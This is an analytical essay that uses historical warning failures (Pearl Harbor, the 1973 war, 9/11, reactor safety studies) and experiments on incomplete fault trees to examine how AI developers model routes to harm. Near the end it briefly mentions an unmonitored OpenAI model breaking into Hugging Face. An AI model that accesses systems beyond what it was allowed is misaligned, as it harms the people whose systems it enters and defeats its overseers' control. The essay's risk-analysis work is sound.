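*Hawaiian Air Force*, a history of the Army's air units on the islands, describes what the alert involved. Crews parked aircraft as close together as possible to make them easier to guard. They boxed ammunition not needed for training and stored it where a saboteur would have trouble reaching it, which put most of the anti-aircraft ammunition far from the guns. At Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, they took the machine-gun ammunition out of the planes, removed it from its belts and put it all in one hangar.

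These precautions are sensible against someone sneaking onto an airfield at night, but they were harmful against bombers because they gave the attackers a few large targets and delayed the defenders' return fire. Japanese planes hit the hangar at Wheeler and destroyed most of the ammunition inside.

In the invented example with routes A, B and C, a safeguard against A could raise the risk from C only if an attacker switched routes. Alert One made an air attack more damaging without any switch, since Japan had already planned to attack by air. Short's measures would have counted as a success if they had been assessed only against sabotage.

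Short had ample information about the danger from the air. In February Marshall had told him that sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine were "the real perils of the situation". A joint estimate by the senior Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii had ranked air attack first. In October Marshall had objected to Short's plan to use airmen as guards. Some of the Army's air commanders wanted to disperse the planes. The Board concluded that the responsible authorities in Washington and Hawaii had all expected an air attack, although several later testified that they had not.

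When the Board asked Short why he had not prepared for the worst, he answered that Washington seemed to expect nothing more than sabotage. A higher alert would also have interrupted training and the ferrying of planes to the Philippines, and he trusted the Navy to detect an approaching fleet. His view of Washington's expectations had some basis. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November named the Philippines, the Thai and Malay coasts and possibly Borneo as likely targets. An Army intelligence message that day called sabotage "probable", though it reached Short after he had made his decision.

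Alert Two would have armed the fighters, opened the air warning centre and sent out long-range patrols, but Short planned to wait for warning of an air attack before ordering it. The Navy, which had agreed to do the long-range patrolling, also expected some warning. Kimmel was saving most of his flying boats for the war. He used a minimum number to look for submarines to the south, where he believed the nearest Japanese bases capable of supporting a full-scale attack were, but the Japanese carriers approached from the north.

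### Israel's conception of war with Egypt

Israel also relied on a warning in 1973. It feared an all-out attack by Egypt and Syria, and because much of its army consisted of reservists, it needed time to call them up. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the war for the Israeli government, blamed the surprise largely on a belief within military intelligence known as "the conception". It had two parts:

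- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and especially to paralyse the Israeli air force by attacking its main airfields.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

These conditions made the whole forecast depend on Egypt's air force. Analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack without the aircraft, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In a fault tree, Egyptian air power would appear as a necessary step on every route to war. This gave analysts something definite to watch, but their estimate of the chance of war would be wrong if even one route did not need the aircraft.

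Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, found such a route by setting a more limited goal. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), Sadat believed a surprise attack could succeed even if Egypt held the captured territory for only a few days, long enough for the superpowers to step in and force both sides to negotiate. Egypt was willing to take losses on the battlefield to get a better position in the talks. Its troops would have to survive Israeli air attacks during those days, but Egypt did not have to destroy Israel's air force first.

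Brookings defines the conception more loosely, as a belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. This definition makes it easier to see that Israeli analysts assumed winning meant recapturing by force the land lost in the 1967 war. They could have counted Egyptian aircraft perfectly and still been wrong, because the count only mattered if Sadat shared their idea of victory.

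The Director of Military Intelligence, Major General Eliyahu Ze'ira, had assured the army that he could always give enough notice for an orderly mobilisation. The commission thought he had no grounds for this promise, but the army had based its defence plans on it and so had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone after a surprise attack. Israel's two apparent protections, a forecast that war was unlikely and a promise of warning if the forecast changed, both came from Military Intelligence. No other body in the country evaluated intelligence, so one mistaken belief could make both fail.

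In the days before the war, the branch received many warning reports. Egypt and Syria had massed forces along the front lines on an unprecedented scale. Analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. Ze'ira also held back from extra measures that might have produced more information, so his confidence in the conception reduced the chance of finding evidence against it. On 5 October that confidence began to weaken, but the branch still put the likelihood of war at "low" and even "lower than low".

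At about 4.30 the next morning, on Yom Kippur, Ze'ira reported that war would begin at six that evening. It began at about two in the afternoon, so the army had about nine and a half hours to prepare instead of the thirteen and a half it expected.

The commission found that the Chief of Staff should have recommended mobilisation even without knowing Sadat's intentions. He should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to the armies facing them, and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October.

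Israeli intelligence had avoided a similar mistake six years earlier. According to Brookings, Aharon Yariv, then head of military intelligence, had believed that Egypt was too busy with a war in Yemen to attack Israel. But he kept an alternative explanation in mind, and he changed his assessment days before the 1967 war, when he saw how Egypt had deployed its air force. Brigadier General Arye Shalev, the head of research in 1973, testified that he had been willing to reconsider the conception from time to time, but the commission found that none of his evaluations had ever departed from it.

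### Bombs in baggage and suicide hijackers

Before 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set U.S. airline security rules, worried more about bombs than about hijackers. The 9/11 Commission (2004) gives three reasons: nobody had hijacked a domestic flight for a decade, the system seemed more vulnerable to explosives than to guns, and officials considered bombs deadlier. Past attacks supported the last view. Terrorists had smuggled a bomb onto Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, and others had planned to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific before Manila authorities broke up the plot in 1995.

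After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Bill Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Many people at first suspected a bomb, though investigators later blamed an exploding fuel tank. The commission's final report, published in 1997, recommended machines and dogs to detect explosives, automated matching of bags to passengers, and closer checks on mail and cargo.

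The Gore Commission tried to look beyond familiar threats. It thought it short-sighted not to plan for chemical or biological agents and missiles, though it considered none of them a significant danger yet. It also observed that some terrorists who worked alone or in loose groups were "not afraid to die". *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, notes that Gore and his colleagues had consulted widely and drawn attention to lax passenger screening. The Gore Commission had identified most of the elements of a suicide hijacking but did not mention one.

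The defences followed the bomb theory closely. Airlines used a computer program called CAPPS to identify passengers who might be dangerous. Staff then scanned those passengers' checked bags for explosives, or kept the bags off the plane until their owners had boarded. Until 1997 such passengers had also faced extra checks of their hand luggage, but the FAA dropped that requirement when it computerised the system. Holding a bag until its owner boards makes sense against a bomber who wants to stay off the plane, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who intends to die on it.

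According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, prescreening picked out nine of the 19 hijackers on the morning of the attacks. Four had checked no bags, so their selection had no effect. Screeners scanned the bags of three others for explosives and then loaded them. Staff held the bags of the remaining two until they had confirmed that both men were on board. These measures were designed to stop bombs in checked bags, not hijackings.

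The FAA assumed that hijackers would have demands. It trained crews to accommodate those demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military. This training was based on decades of experience in which longer hijackings had been more likely to end peacefully. Airlines allowed knives with blades under four inches, which the FAA did not consider menacing. The commission concluded that a stronger cockpit door would have made little difference while crews had a policy of cooperating with hijackers.

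FAA staff had nevertheless officially considered suicide hijacking since at least March 1998. In August 1999, a paper by the agency's civil aviation security intelligence office on the hijacking threat from Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios. The analysts called it "an option of last resort" and judged it unlikely because it offered no chance to negotiate the release of Omar Abdel Rahman and other imprisoned extremists.

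That conclusion follows if the hijackers want to free prisoners, and the analysts had evidence that they did. An intelligence briefing for Clinton in December 1998 had reported that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free prisoners. But hijackers who wanted to kill people had no need to negotiate. As in Israel, the analysts had ruled out a method based on an assumption about what the enemy wanted.

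The FAA came close to correcting this. In security briefings to airports in the spring of 2001, it noted that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight. But in presentations to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, it reported "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". That summer it told the industry to be more vigilant but made no major changes to its defences against hijacking.

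Other parts of the government had encountered the idea too. In 1995 one of the Manila plotters told the police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 intelligence agencies received a report, which they could not corroborate, that a Libyan group hoped to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. The military command that defended North American airspace practised against hijacked aircraft, but only ones arriving from overseas, and it assumed it would have time to send up fighters. Its planners considered an exercise in which an airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

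These reports look more striking together than they did at the time. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threats, or more. The FAA had no credible and specific intelligence that anyone was plotting such an attack in the United States. But the 9/11 Commission thought a serious review could have suggested changes, and some of these did not require knowledge of a plot. Hardening every cockpit door would have been expensive, but telling crews that some hijackers might not want to negotiate would probably have cost very little.

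### Unlisted, discounted or crowded out

The Navy had discounted a torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor. Admiral Stark considered the possibility but thought the harbour too shallow to need much protection. By June 1941 the Navy no longer believed that any depth was safe, but it still judged an attack in shallow water less likely. It did not make a new decision about anti-torpedo nets in response to the new evidence.

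Before the Army's airfields were bombed, concern about sabotage had crowded out concern about air attack. Knox had ranked air attack above sabotage, and the commanders in Hawaii had planned for an air attack. But Short devoted his first response to sabotage, which Knox had thought the existing defences could handle.

In 1973, Israeli intelligence considered an attack but repeatedly discounted it as unlikely. It may never have considered the limited war that Sadat chose. According to Brookings, a meeting held purely to challenge basic assumptions would probably have led the Israelis to look further into how Egypt defined victory, which suggests that they had not looked far. Once they had dismissed war as a whole, they had little reason to list the kinds of war Egypt might fight.

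Before September 11, the Gore Commission's report did not include suicide hijacking, while the FAA had listed it and discounted it. Officials had once built their defences around ordinary hijacking but had since turned most of their attention to bombs. A wider search might have helped the Gore Commission. The FAA's analysts had already identified suicide hijacking, but they needed a reason to doubt that the hijackers would want to negotiate.

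## How far the history of warning failures supports the diagnosis

In 1941, 1973 and 2001, defenders prepared for one kind of attack and suffered another that they had discounted or neglected. But most of the best-known scholars of surprise attack attribute warning failures mainly to confusing evidence, leaders who dismiss what they hear, or a lack of precise information, rather than to fixation on a single mechanism.

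### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, distinguished signals from noise in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Signals were evidence of the coming attack, and noise was all the evidence that pointed elsewhere. She found that Washington had plenty of signals in 1941, but no agency had all of them. Secrecy and bureaucracy held some back, and signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia drew attention away from others.

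The noise looked like credible evidence at the time. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes Wohlstetter's finding that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations". Some of that evidence was correct, since Japan did attack the Philippines and the Malay coast, as the Navy had warned it might.

On this account, fixation is mainly a symptom of mixed evidence. People need some expectation to sort such evidence, and it rarely forces them to give up a wrong one. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, came closer to treating fixation as the cause. He saw the danger in "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials keep worrying about the few threats they know well, whether or not those are the likely ones.

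American planners had, however, expected an air attack. In a joint exercise in February 1932, Admiral Harry Yarnell's carriers surprised Oahu with a mock air raid on a Sunday morning, and in 1941 the senior air commanders in Hawaii still ranked air attack as the top threat. Schelling's phrase fits General Short's choice of a sabotage alert better than it fits the planning. Planners had known about this route for nine years, so a gap in their list of threats does not seem to explain the failure.

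### Leaders who dismiss a correct warning

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that some failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent when they judge it, and reforms meant to prevent failures lose their effect over time. He attributes major failures primarily to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less to analysts who overlook data.

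Fixation is again a symptom here, and correcting it can cause the opposite error. In 1973 people disregarded signs of war because they contradicted finished intelligence assessments. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis. Advice to trust analysts less would have helped in 1973 but done harm in the Cyprus crisis. Betts similarly thinks that devil's advocates and worst-case analysis create new problems while solving old ones.

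The record of reform partly supports his view. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed reforms including an intelligence adviser for the prime minister and a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry. The United States already had counterparts to these, yet its intelligence agencies had also failed to foresee the war. Despite what Military Strategy Magazine calls a "vast literature" on the 1973 failure, Israel was caught by surprise again in October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people.

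Betts also retells a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. He was "only wrong twice". A forecaster like this has an excellent record but gives no warning of the wars, and each year of peace makes it harder to argue with him.

Even if some failures are inevitable, their number is not fixed. According to *In Print* (2007), a Federation of American Scientists notice of Betts's later book, he favours incremental reform and objects mainly to radical schemes that may do more harm than good.

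### The dispute over 1973

The Agranat Commission came closest to naming fixation as the cause. It blamed Israel's surprise largely on "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not fight without more air power. Revisionists have since argued that this belief explains much less of the surprise than the commission thought.

Uri Bar-Joseph, a professor at Haifa University, puts more weight on the conduct of Eliyahu Ze'ira, the head of Israeli military intelligence. Israel had reportedly attached listening devices to telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), a summary of Bar-Joseph's research, the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, counted on these devices to alert them to any Arab move. A few months before the war, Egypt obtained one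 of the devices. Officials feared exposing the rest, so they gave Ze'ira sole authority to switch them on. When Egypt began a large exercise on 1 October, officers repeatedly begged him to do so, but he refused until the morning of the war.

Ze'ira never told his superiors that the devices were off. Dayan and the Chief of Staff, David Elazar, believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing useful, so the silence reassured them. In *The "Special Means of Collection"*, Bar-Joseph (2013) calls this misunderstanding the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its decision not to mobilise.

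It is still unclear why Ze'ira refused. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, looked for a psychological explanation in the desire for a definite conclusion. His certainty may have been part of the cause, but it did so much damage because he also controlled the best means of testing it. Many of his subordinates did not share it. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the branch still rated the probability as low in the assessment it sent out that day.

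INSS's *Sudden attack* (2022) reports that Bar-Joseph now argues more generally that failures of warning often begin with conscious acts by intelligence chiefs. Adam Raz goes further and rejects the conception altogether as an explanation of Ze'ira's actions.

In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (2023), the journalist Amir Oren blames the politicians. He points out that 36 hours before the attack, Israel's leaders set aside the "low probability" assessment and began to assume that war might be close. They still did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army would hold. Israel had one division in Sinai, and Egypt attacked with five. Oren argues that the real conception was this confidence in the regular army, together with Meir's belief that Israel could safely refuse to negotiate over the territory. The Agranat Commission examined neither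 Meir's diplomacy nor her strategy.

Oren also partly defends the analysts' reasoning, since they drew the condition about air power from Egyptian discussions and documents that a source close to Sadat had passed to Israel. Their mistake was failing to update it. Sadat wanted a weapon that could threaten Israeli cities, and by early summer 1973 he had Scud missiles in Egypt, but Israeli intelligence judged that his army probably could not use them yet.

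The revisionists make it hard to attribute the surprise to one idea about Egypt's air force. But in Oren's alternative explanation, Israel's leaders also relied on a single untested belief, this one about their own defences. An AI developer could make the same mistake even with a complete list of routes to harm, by overestimating the safeguard on one of them.

### What studies of failure leave out

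According to *Early Warning Revisited*, scholars spent several decades concentrating on successful surprise military attacks such as Pearl Harbor. This focus makes it difficult to identify causes. Even if investigators find a fixed idea behind every disaster, they also need to know how often people held fixed ideas when warnings worked.

Finding a fixed idea behind most warning failures doesn't show that fixed ideas make failure more likely, because they may be just as common among successes. Suppose an intelligence service faces 100 threats and misses ten, and investigators find a fixed idea behind nine of the ten misses. If the service also had a fixed idea in 81 of its 90 successes, it missed 9 of the 90 threats where it had one and 1 of the 10 where it didn't, which is 10% in both cases. These numbers are invented, but fixed ideas may well be that common, since, as Oren argues, no government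 can plan without working assumptions.

Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If a country detects a planned attack and mobilises, the attacker may call it off, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Oren thinks that if Israel had mobilised, Sadat could have called off his attack, mocked the Israelis for panicking and waited for another chance. Israeli commanders had put the probability of an attack higher in May 1973 than they did in October. No attack came in May, and Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers who had disagreed with him.

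Hindsight also distorts the cases that historians do study. Wohlstetter wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", and the 9/11 Commission quoted this as a caution to itself. Anyone who knows that hijackers flew planes into buildings will search the files for mentions of planes and find them. But between 1998 and 2001 American officials also received briefings on bin Laden's threat to shoot at aircraft with missiles, his interest in biological and radiological weapons, and a possible hostage plot. If one of those attacks had happened instead, the briefing about it would now look like the warning that everyone ignored.

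### Warnings that worked

A few researchers have compared warning failures with successes. Wohlstetter's *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965) compares the weeks before Pearl Harbor with those before the Cuban missile crisis, when American reconnaissance found the Soviet missiles in time for Washington to respond. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl of the US Naval Postgraduate School argues that warning works when precise information reaches decision-makers who are willing to act on it. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, before which Admiral Chester Nimitz accepted the warnings of a carrier attack.

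Reviewers disagree about what Dahl found. According to one review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, good information was available before both battles, and the main difference was how receptive the commanders were. According to another review in the same journal, Dahl concluded that precise intelligence was also lacking before Pearl Harbor. Fixation could be part of the cause if the first review is right, because the commanders' expectations would then explain much of the failure. If the second is right, even an open-minded commander would have had little to act on.

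Dahl's evidence on terrorism is more extensive. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) analysed 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. Outside intervention, mostly by police and intelligence agencies, stopped 128 of them. Of the 89 stopped inside the United States, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications played a part in only 11, and interrogations of detainees in 7.

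In one case, a group of men took a video to an electronics shop to have it copied to a DVD. An employee saw that it showed them firing what he thought were automatic rifles, and he called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group, which was planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. The plotters had revealed themselves, so nobody had to imagine an attack on Fort Dix in advance to discover the plan.

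For Dahl, then, fixation on a mechanism is largely irrelevant. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), he argues that greater imagination will not prevent the next disaster. His best example is from 1993, when the agencies that had failed to stop the World Trade Center bombing broke up a plot against other New York landmarks a few months later. He thinks the first attack pushed them to look for groups planning something similar and made their leaders listen. Precise intelligence succeeded in this case, but officials also found the kind of threat they had just learned to expect.

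Dahl acknowledges that his 176 cases are all failed plots, the reverse of the usual problem, so informants might have been just as common in the attacks that succeeded. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues observed in *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) that direct comparisons of failed and successful plots are scarce. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), which Dahl wrote with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson, includes both. Of its 121 plots from 1993 to 2017, 15 succeeded completely and ten in part. The researchers could tell when 114 of the plots came to light, and more than half of those (61) did so at the earliest stage, when the plotters were first communicating their intentions.

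The exceptions were people who acted alone. Only 14% of the plots involved a true "lone wolf", but 63% of the attackers whom the researchers classed as definite or possible lone wolves had some success. This fits Dahl's explanation, since someone who confides in nobody is hard to inform on, but it also shows that his remedy is weakest against people who act alone.

### The 9/11 Commission's four steps

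The 9/11 Commission drew nearly the opposite lesson from Dahl's and looked for a way to make imagination routine. It found that American intelligence agencies had been refining methods against surprise attack since Pearl Harbor, and that almost all of these had four steps in common:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
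3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that trigger an earlier warning.

The commission applied the steps to an attack using aircraft. Analysts at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center who put themselves in al Qaeda's place would soon have seen that the main difficulty was finding someone able to fly a large jet and willing to die. That would have suggested an indicator, such as possible terrorists training on large jets or trying to buy flight simulators. Agencies could then have asked for reports of such activity, and aviation officials could have looked for weaknesses in the defences.

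Nobody did this, so the reports that did come in had little effect. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists interested in aircraft training in Arizona. In August, officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he acted suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The head of the CIA heard about the arrest in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the warnings did not change. This is a problem for Dahl, because ordinary local work had produced fairly precise information and the people who received it did not know what it meant.

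The commission concluded that the methods "were not really tried", rather than that they had failed. It made one important exception for al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There, analysts had applied the full method to mechanisms that everyone already regarded as catastrophic. AI developers' capability thresholds concentrate on several of the same weapons.

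This remedy requires more analysis of mechanisms. The commission complained that officials had analysed too few mechanisms and had rarely got past the first step. In 1998, for example, Richard Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to approve the rules for using them, and had no procedure for getting that approval. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

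The four steps give only limited protection against a wrong judgement about likelihood. The FAA's analysts completed the first step by listing suicide hijacking, but then judged it unlikely. The second and fourth steps cover only the most dangerous possibilities, so analysts may drop a route they have discounted and then not collect the evidence that might change their judgement. The commission's example also benefits from hindsight, because it starts from the one scenario that came true. Real analysts would have had to choose indicators for many scenarios and deal with the false alarms.

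### From surprise attacks to AI

The analogy is closest when someone tries to misuse an AI model. Like Sadat or al Qaeda, that person can look for whatever the defenders have neglected. Al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not get into the United States, which is one reason the 9/11 Commission doubted that a watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks. Similarly, someone whom one model refuses to help can try another model or another weapon.

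How often attackers change methods is less certain. START found more bombings among the foiled plots and more armed assaults among the successful ones. Some attackers may have turned to guns because police were good at catching bomb-makers, or guns may just be easier to use. Also, in many of the plots that authorities stopped late, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

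Dahl's remedy also applies to misuse, with one complication. A plotter who gets technical help from a model may need fewer accomplices, which may leave fewer people who could report the plot. But the developer may have a record of the conversation, which is useful only if somebody checks it. Israel's leaders felt reassured by devices that were switched off, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

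In accidents, as with the faulty ambulance dispatcher, nobody chooses how the harm happens. Past frequencies are therefore a better guide to accidents than to attacks, at least while the technology stays the same.

The defenders' own errors, however, do not require an enemy. Only an adversary would have improved its torpedoes to work in water shallower than Admiral Stark's 75-foot minimum, but the attack at Taranto suggests that the figure was too high from the start. An engineer who relies on a poor estimate of how a dispatch system can fail makes the same mistake without an adversary. The closest equivalent to Dahl's informants would be staff and users who report that something looks wrong. Like the shop employee, they can do this without a threat model.

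Slow social harms fit least well. Gradual disempowerment has no date of attack, nobody needs to conceal it, and much of the evidence would be public. Blocking one route might still fail to reduce the harm, but because of competition rather than an adversary searching for a gap. This case is closer to Betts's account, in which leaders hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, than to Wohlstetter's, in which analysts search through noise. The 9/11 Commission described the same difficulty, observing that it is "hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor".

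## Why an incomplete list of routes looks complete

Psychologists can test directly how much the gaps in a list affect the people who rely on it, which the history of surprise attacks can't show because nobody can rerun 1941 with a different list of threats. An experimenter can give two groups the same problem, remove part of the list for one group, and see whether its members allow for what is missing.

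### The car that would not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment of this kind they had published two years earlier. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each type of fault had caused. The students worked from a fault tree with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "All Other Problems", and the researchers warned the students in the instructions that the named branches probably did not include everything.

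The 93 students who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of the delays under "other". Another 29 saw a tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, to which the first group had assigned 39%. If they had allowed fully for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8% under "other", but they put only 14%. They assigned most of the missing share to the faults still listed, raising the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%. A third group of 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and also put far too little under "other".

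The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table shows the answer someone would give if they ignored the missing faults entirely and scaled up the rest so they total 100%.

| Group and missing branches | Share "other" should have received | Share it received | Share if the missing faults did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
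| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

The students in the first row answered almost as if they had never heard of ignition trouble. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics got about a third of the way from the last column to the right answer. Still, they gave "other" less than half of what it should have had, on a subject they dealt with every day. Only 29 mechanics took part across both versions of the tree, so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

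"Should" here means consistent with the answers of the people who saw the full tree. Nobody compared the answers with repair records, and the first group may have given too much weight to the branches in front of them. The experiment shows that people give the same faults very different weights depending on whether the faults are named.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start, whatever the cause. This is more worrying for risk assessment than the shares are, because leaving out routes made the outcome itself seem less likely.

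### Three explanations

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) take it as established that when a branch is pruned from a fault tree, people do not move all of its probability to "other". They test three possible reasons for this.

One reason an incomplete list looks complete is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues found the same tendency in estimates of causes of death. People thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers reported homicides far more often than disease. Similarly, people think of a fault more readily when its branch is printed than when it falls under "other".

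Another possible explanation is ambiguity. Someone who finds no branch for the starting system might remember that a starter motor can fail but file that fault under "battery". This could explain why the battery's share rose, but it fits the second study poorly, because moving faults between headings should leave the total unchanged.

The third is credibility. A reader may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main faults, in which case it is sensible to infer that "other" is small. Similarly, when Anthropic states in a risk report that its threat modelling is sufficient, a reviewer who trusts the company has some reason to expect the missing pathways to be minor. Anthropic's own staff can't rely on this reasoning, because they drew up the list.

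### How detail changes a judgement

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is *A*'s share of the total:

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

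Listing the parts of *A*, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support. "An accident at the plant" gets less support than "a fire, a flood, a burst pipe or some other accident at the plant", although both cover the same events. Unpacking *A* therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking *B* lowers it. "All other problems" lists none of the routes it covers, so dozens of routes together get only the support given to one vague phrase.

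In the car experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (reprinted as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. Adding detail without splitting a branch had only small effects, so the number of headings may matter more than how much an analyst writes under each.

Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking affects judgements of probability more than judgements of frequency. The students were estimating frequencies, out of 100 delays, so an expert estimating the probability of a single unprecedented event may be even more sensitive than they were to how the event is divided up.

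The theory implies that if people judge only two possibilities, such as a disaster and its absence, their two estimates will add up to 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the sum was sometimes more than 100% and sometimes less.

Unpacking adds alternatives, any of which would be enough. An analyst can also add steps that must all happen, which can only make a route less likely. People who judge the longer story more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than another group gave to the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe even though it was less likely.

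Both effects favour the routes that a threat model already describes. A detailed account of a novice making a pathogen may seem more plausible with each added step, while all the unnamed ways an AI system could contribute to 50 deaths are considered as one item. Writing out the steps can be useful, but a vivid account is poor evidence that the route deserves most of the budget.

### The Reactor Safety Study

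Nuclear engineers have tested an incomplete list of accident routes against events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study team analysed two reactors closely, extended the results to 100, and gave the estimate a fivefold margin of error.

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts under Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too small. Slovic and colleagues attributed this to the original team's procedure for setting margins, which was known to produce overconfidence. When people choose a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value,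 the value falls outside it 20 to 50% of the time instead of 2%.

The reviewers accepted that no fault tree can include everything. They counted a missing sequence of failures as important if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had found one in the three years since the study was published. They reasoned that if such sequences existed, their early stages should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of operation, but with one possible exception they had not. Some reviewers concluded that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system and show with confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could establish.

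The possible exception was Browns Ferry in Alabama, where in 1975 a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The study had considered fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people, and concluded that they added almost nothing to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. But Browns Ferry also gave them a reason to think the risk estimate might be too high. The operators had adapted during the emergency, and the study did not account for this because nobody knew how to quantify it.

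The NRC (1979) responded in a January 1979 policy statement, withdrawing its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreeing that the peer review had been inadequate.

The industry was more confident in the numbers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, thought Lewis's group had found little that its own 1975 reviews had not. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were probably quite pessimistic, and could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

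### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the supply of water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape for more than two hours. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the reactor vessel held. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to poor training and control-room design.

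The Three Mile Island accident combined a transient (a disturbance in normal operation), a small loss of coolant, and human error, all of which the Reactor Safety Study had identified as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. In broad outline, then, the accident was a crowded-out route. The operators' decision to cut back the cooling is harder to classify because it was an error of commission, which fault trees built according to NASA's handbook usually omit.

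The accident was surprising on the study's figures, but it doesn't refute the estimate of 1 in 20,000. Over 400 reactor-years, that rate gives about a 2% chance of at least one core melt, and a rate five times higher gives about 10%.

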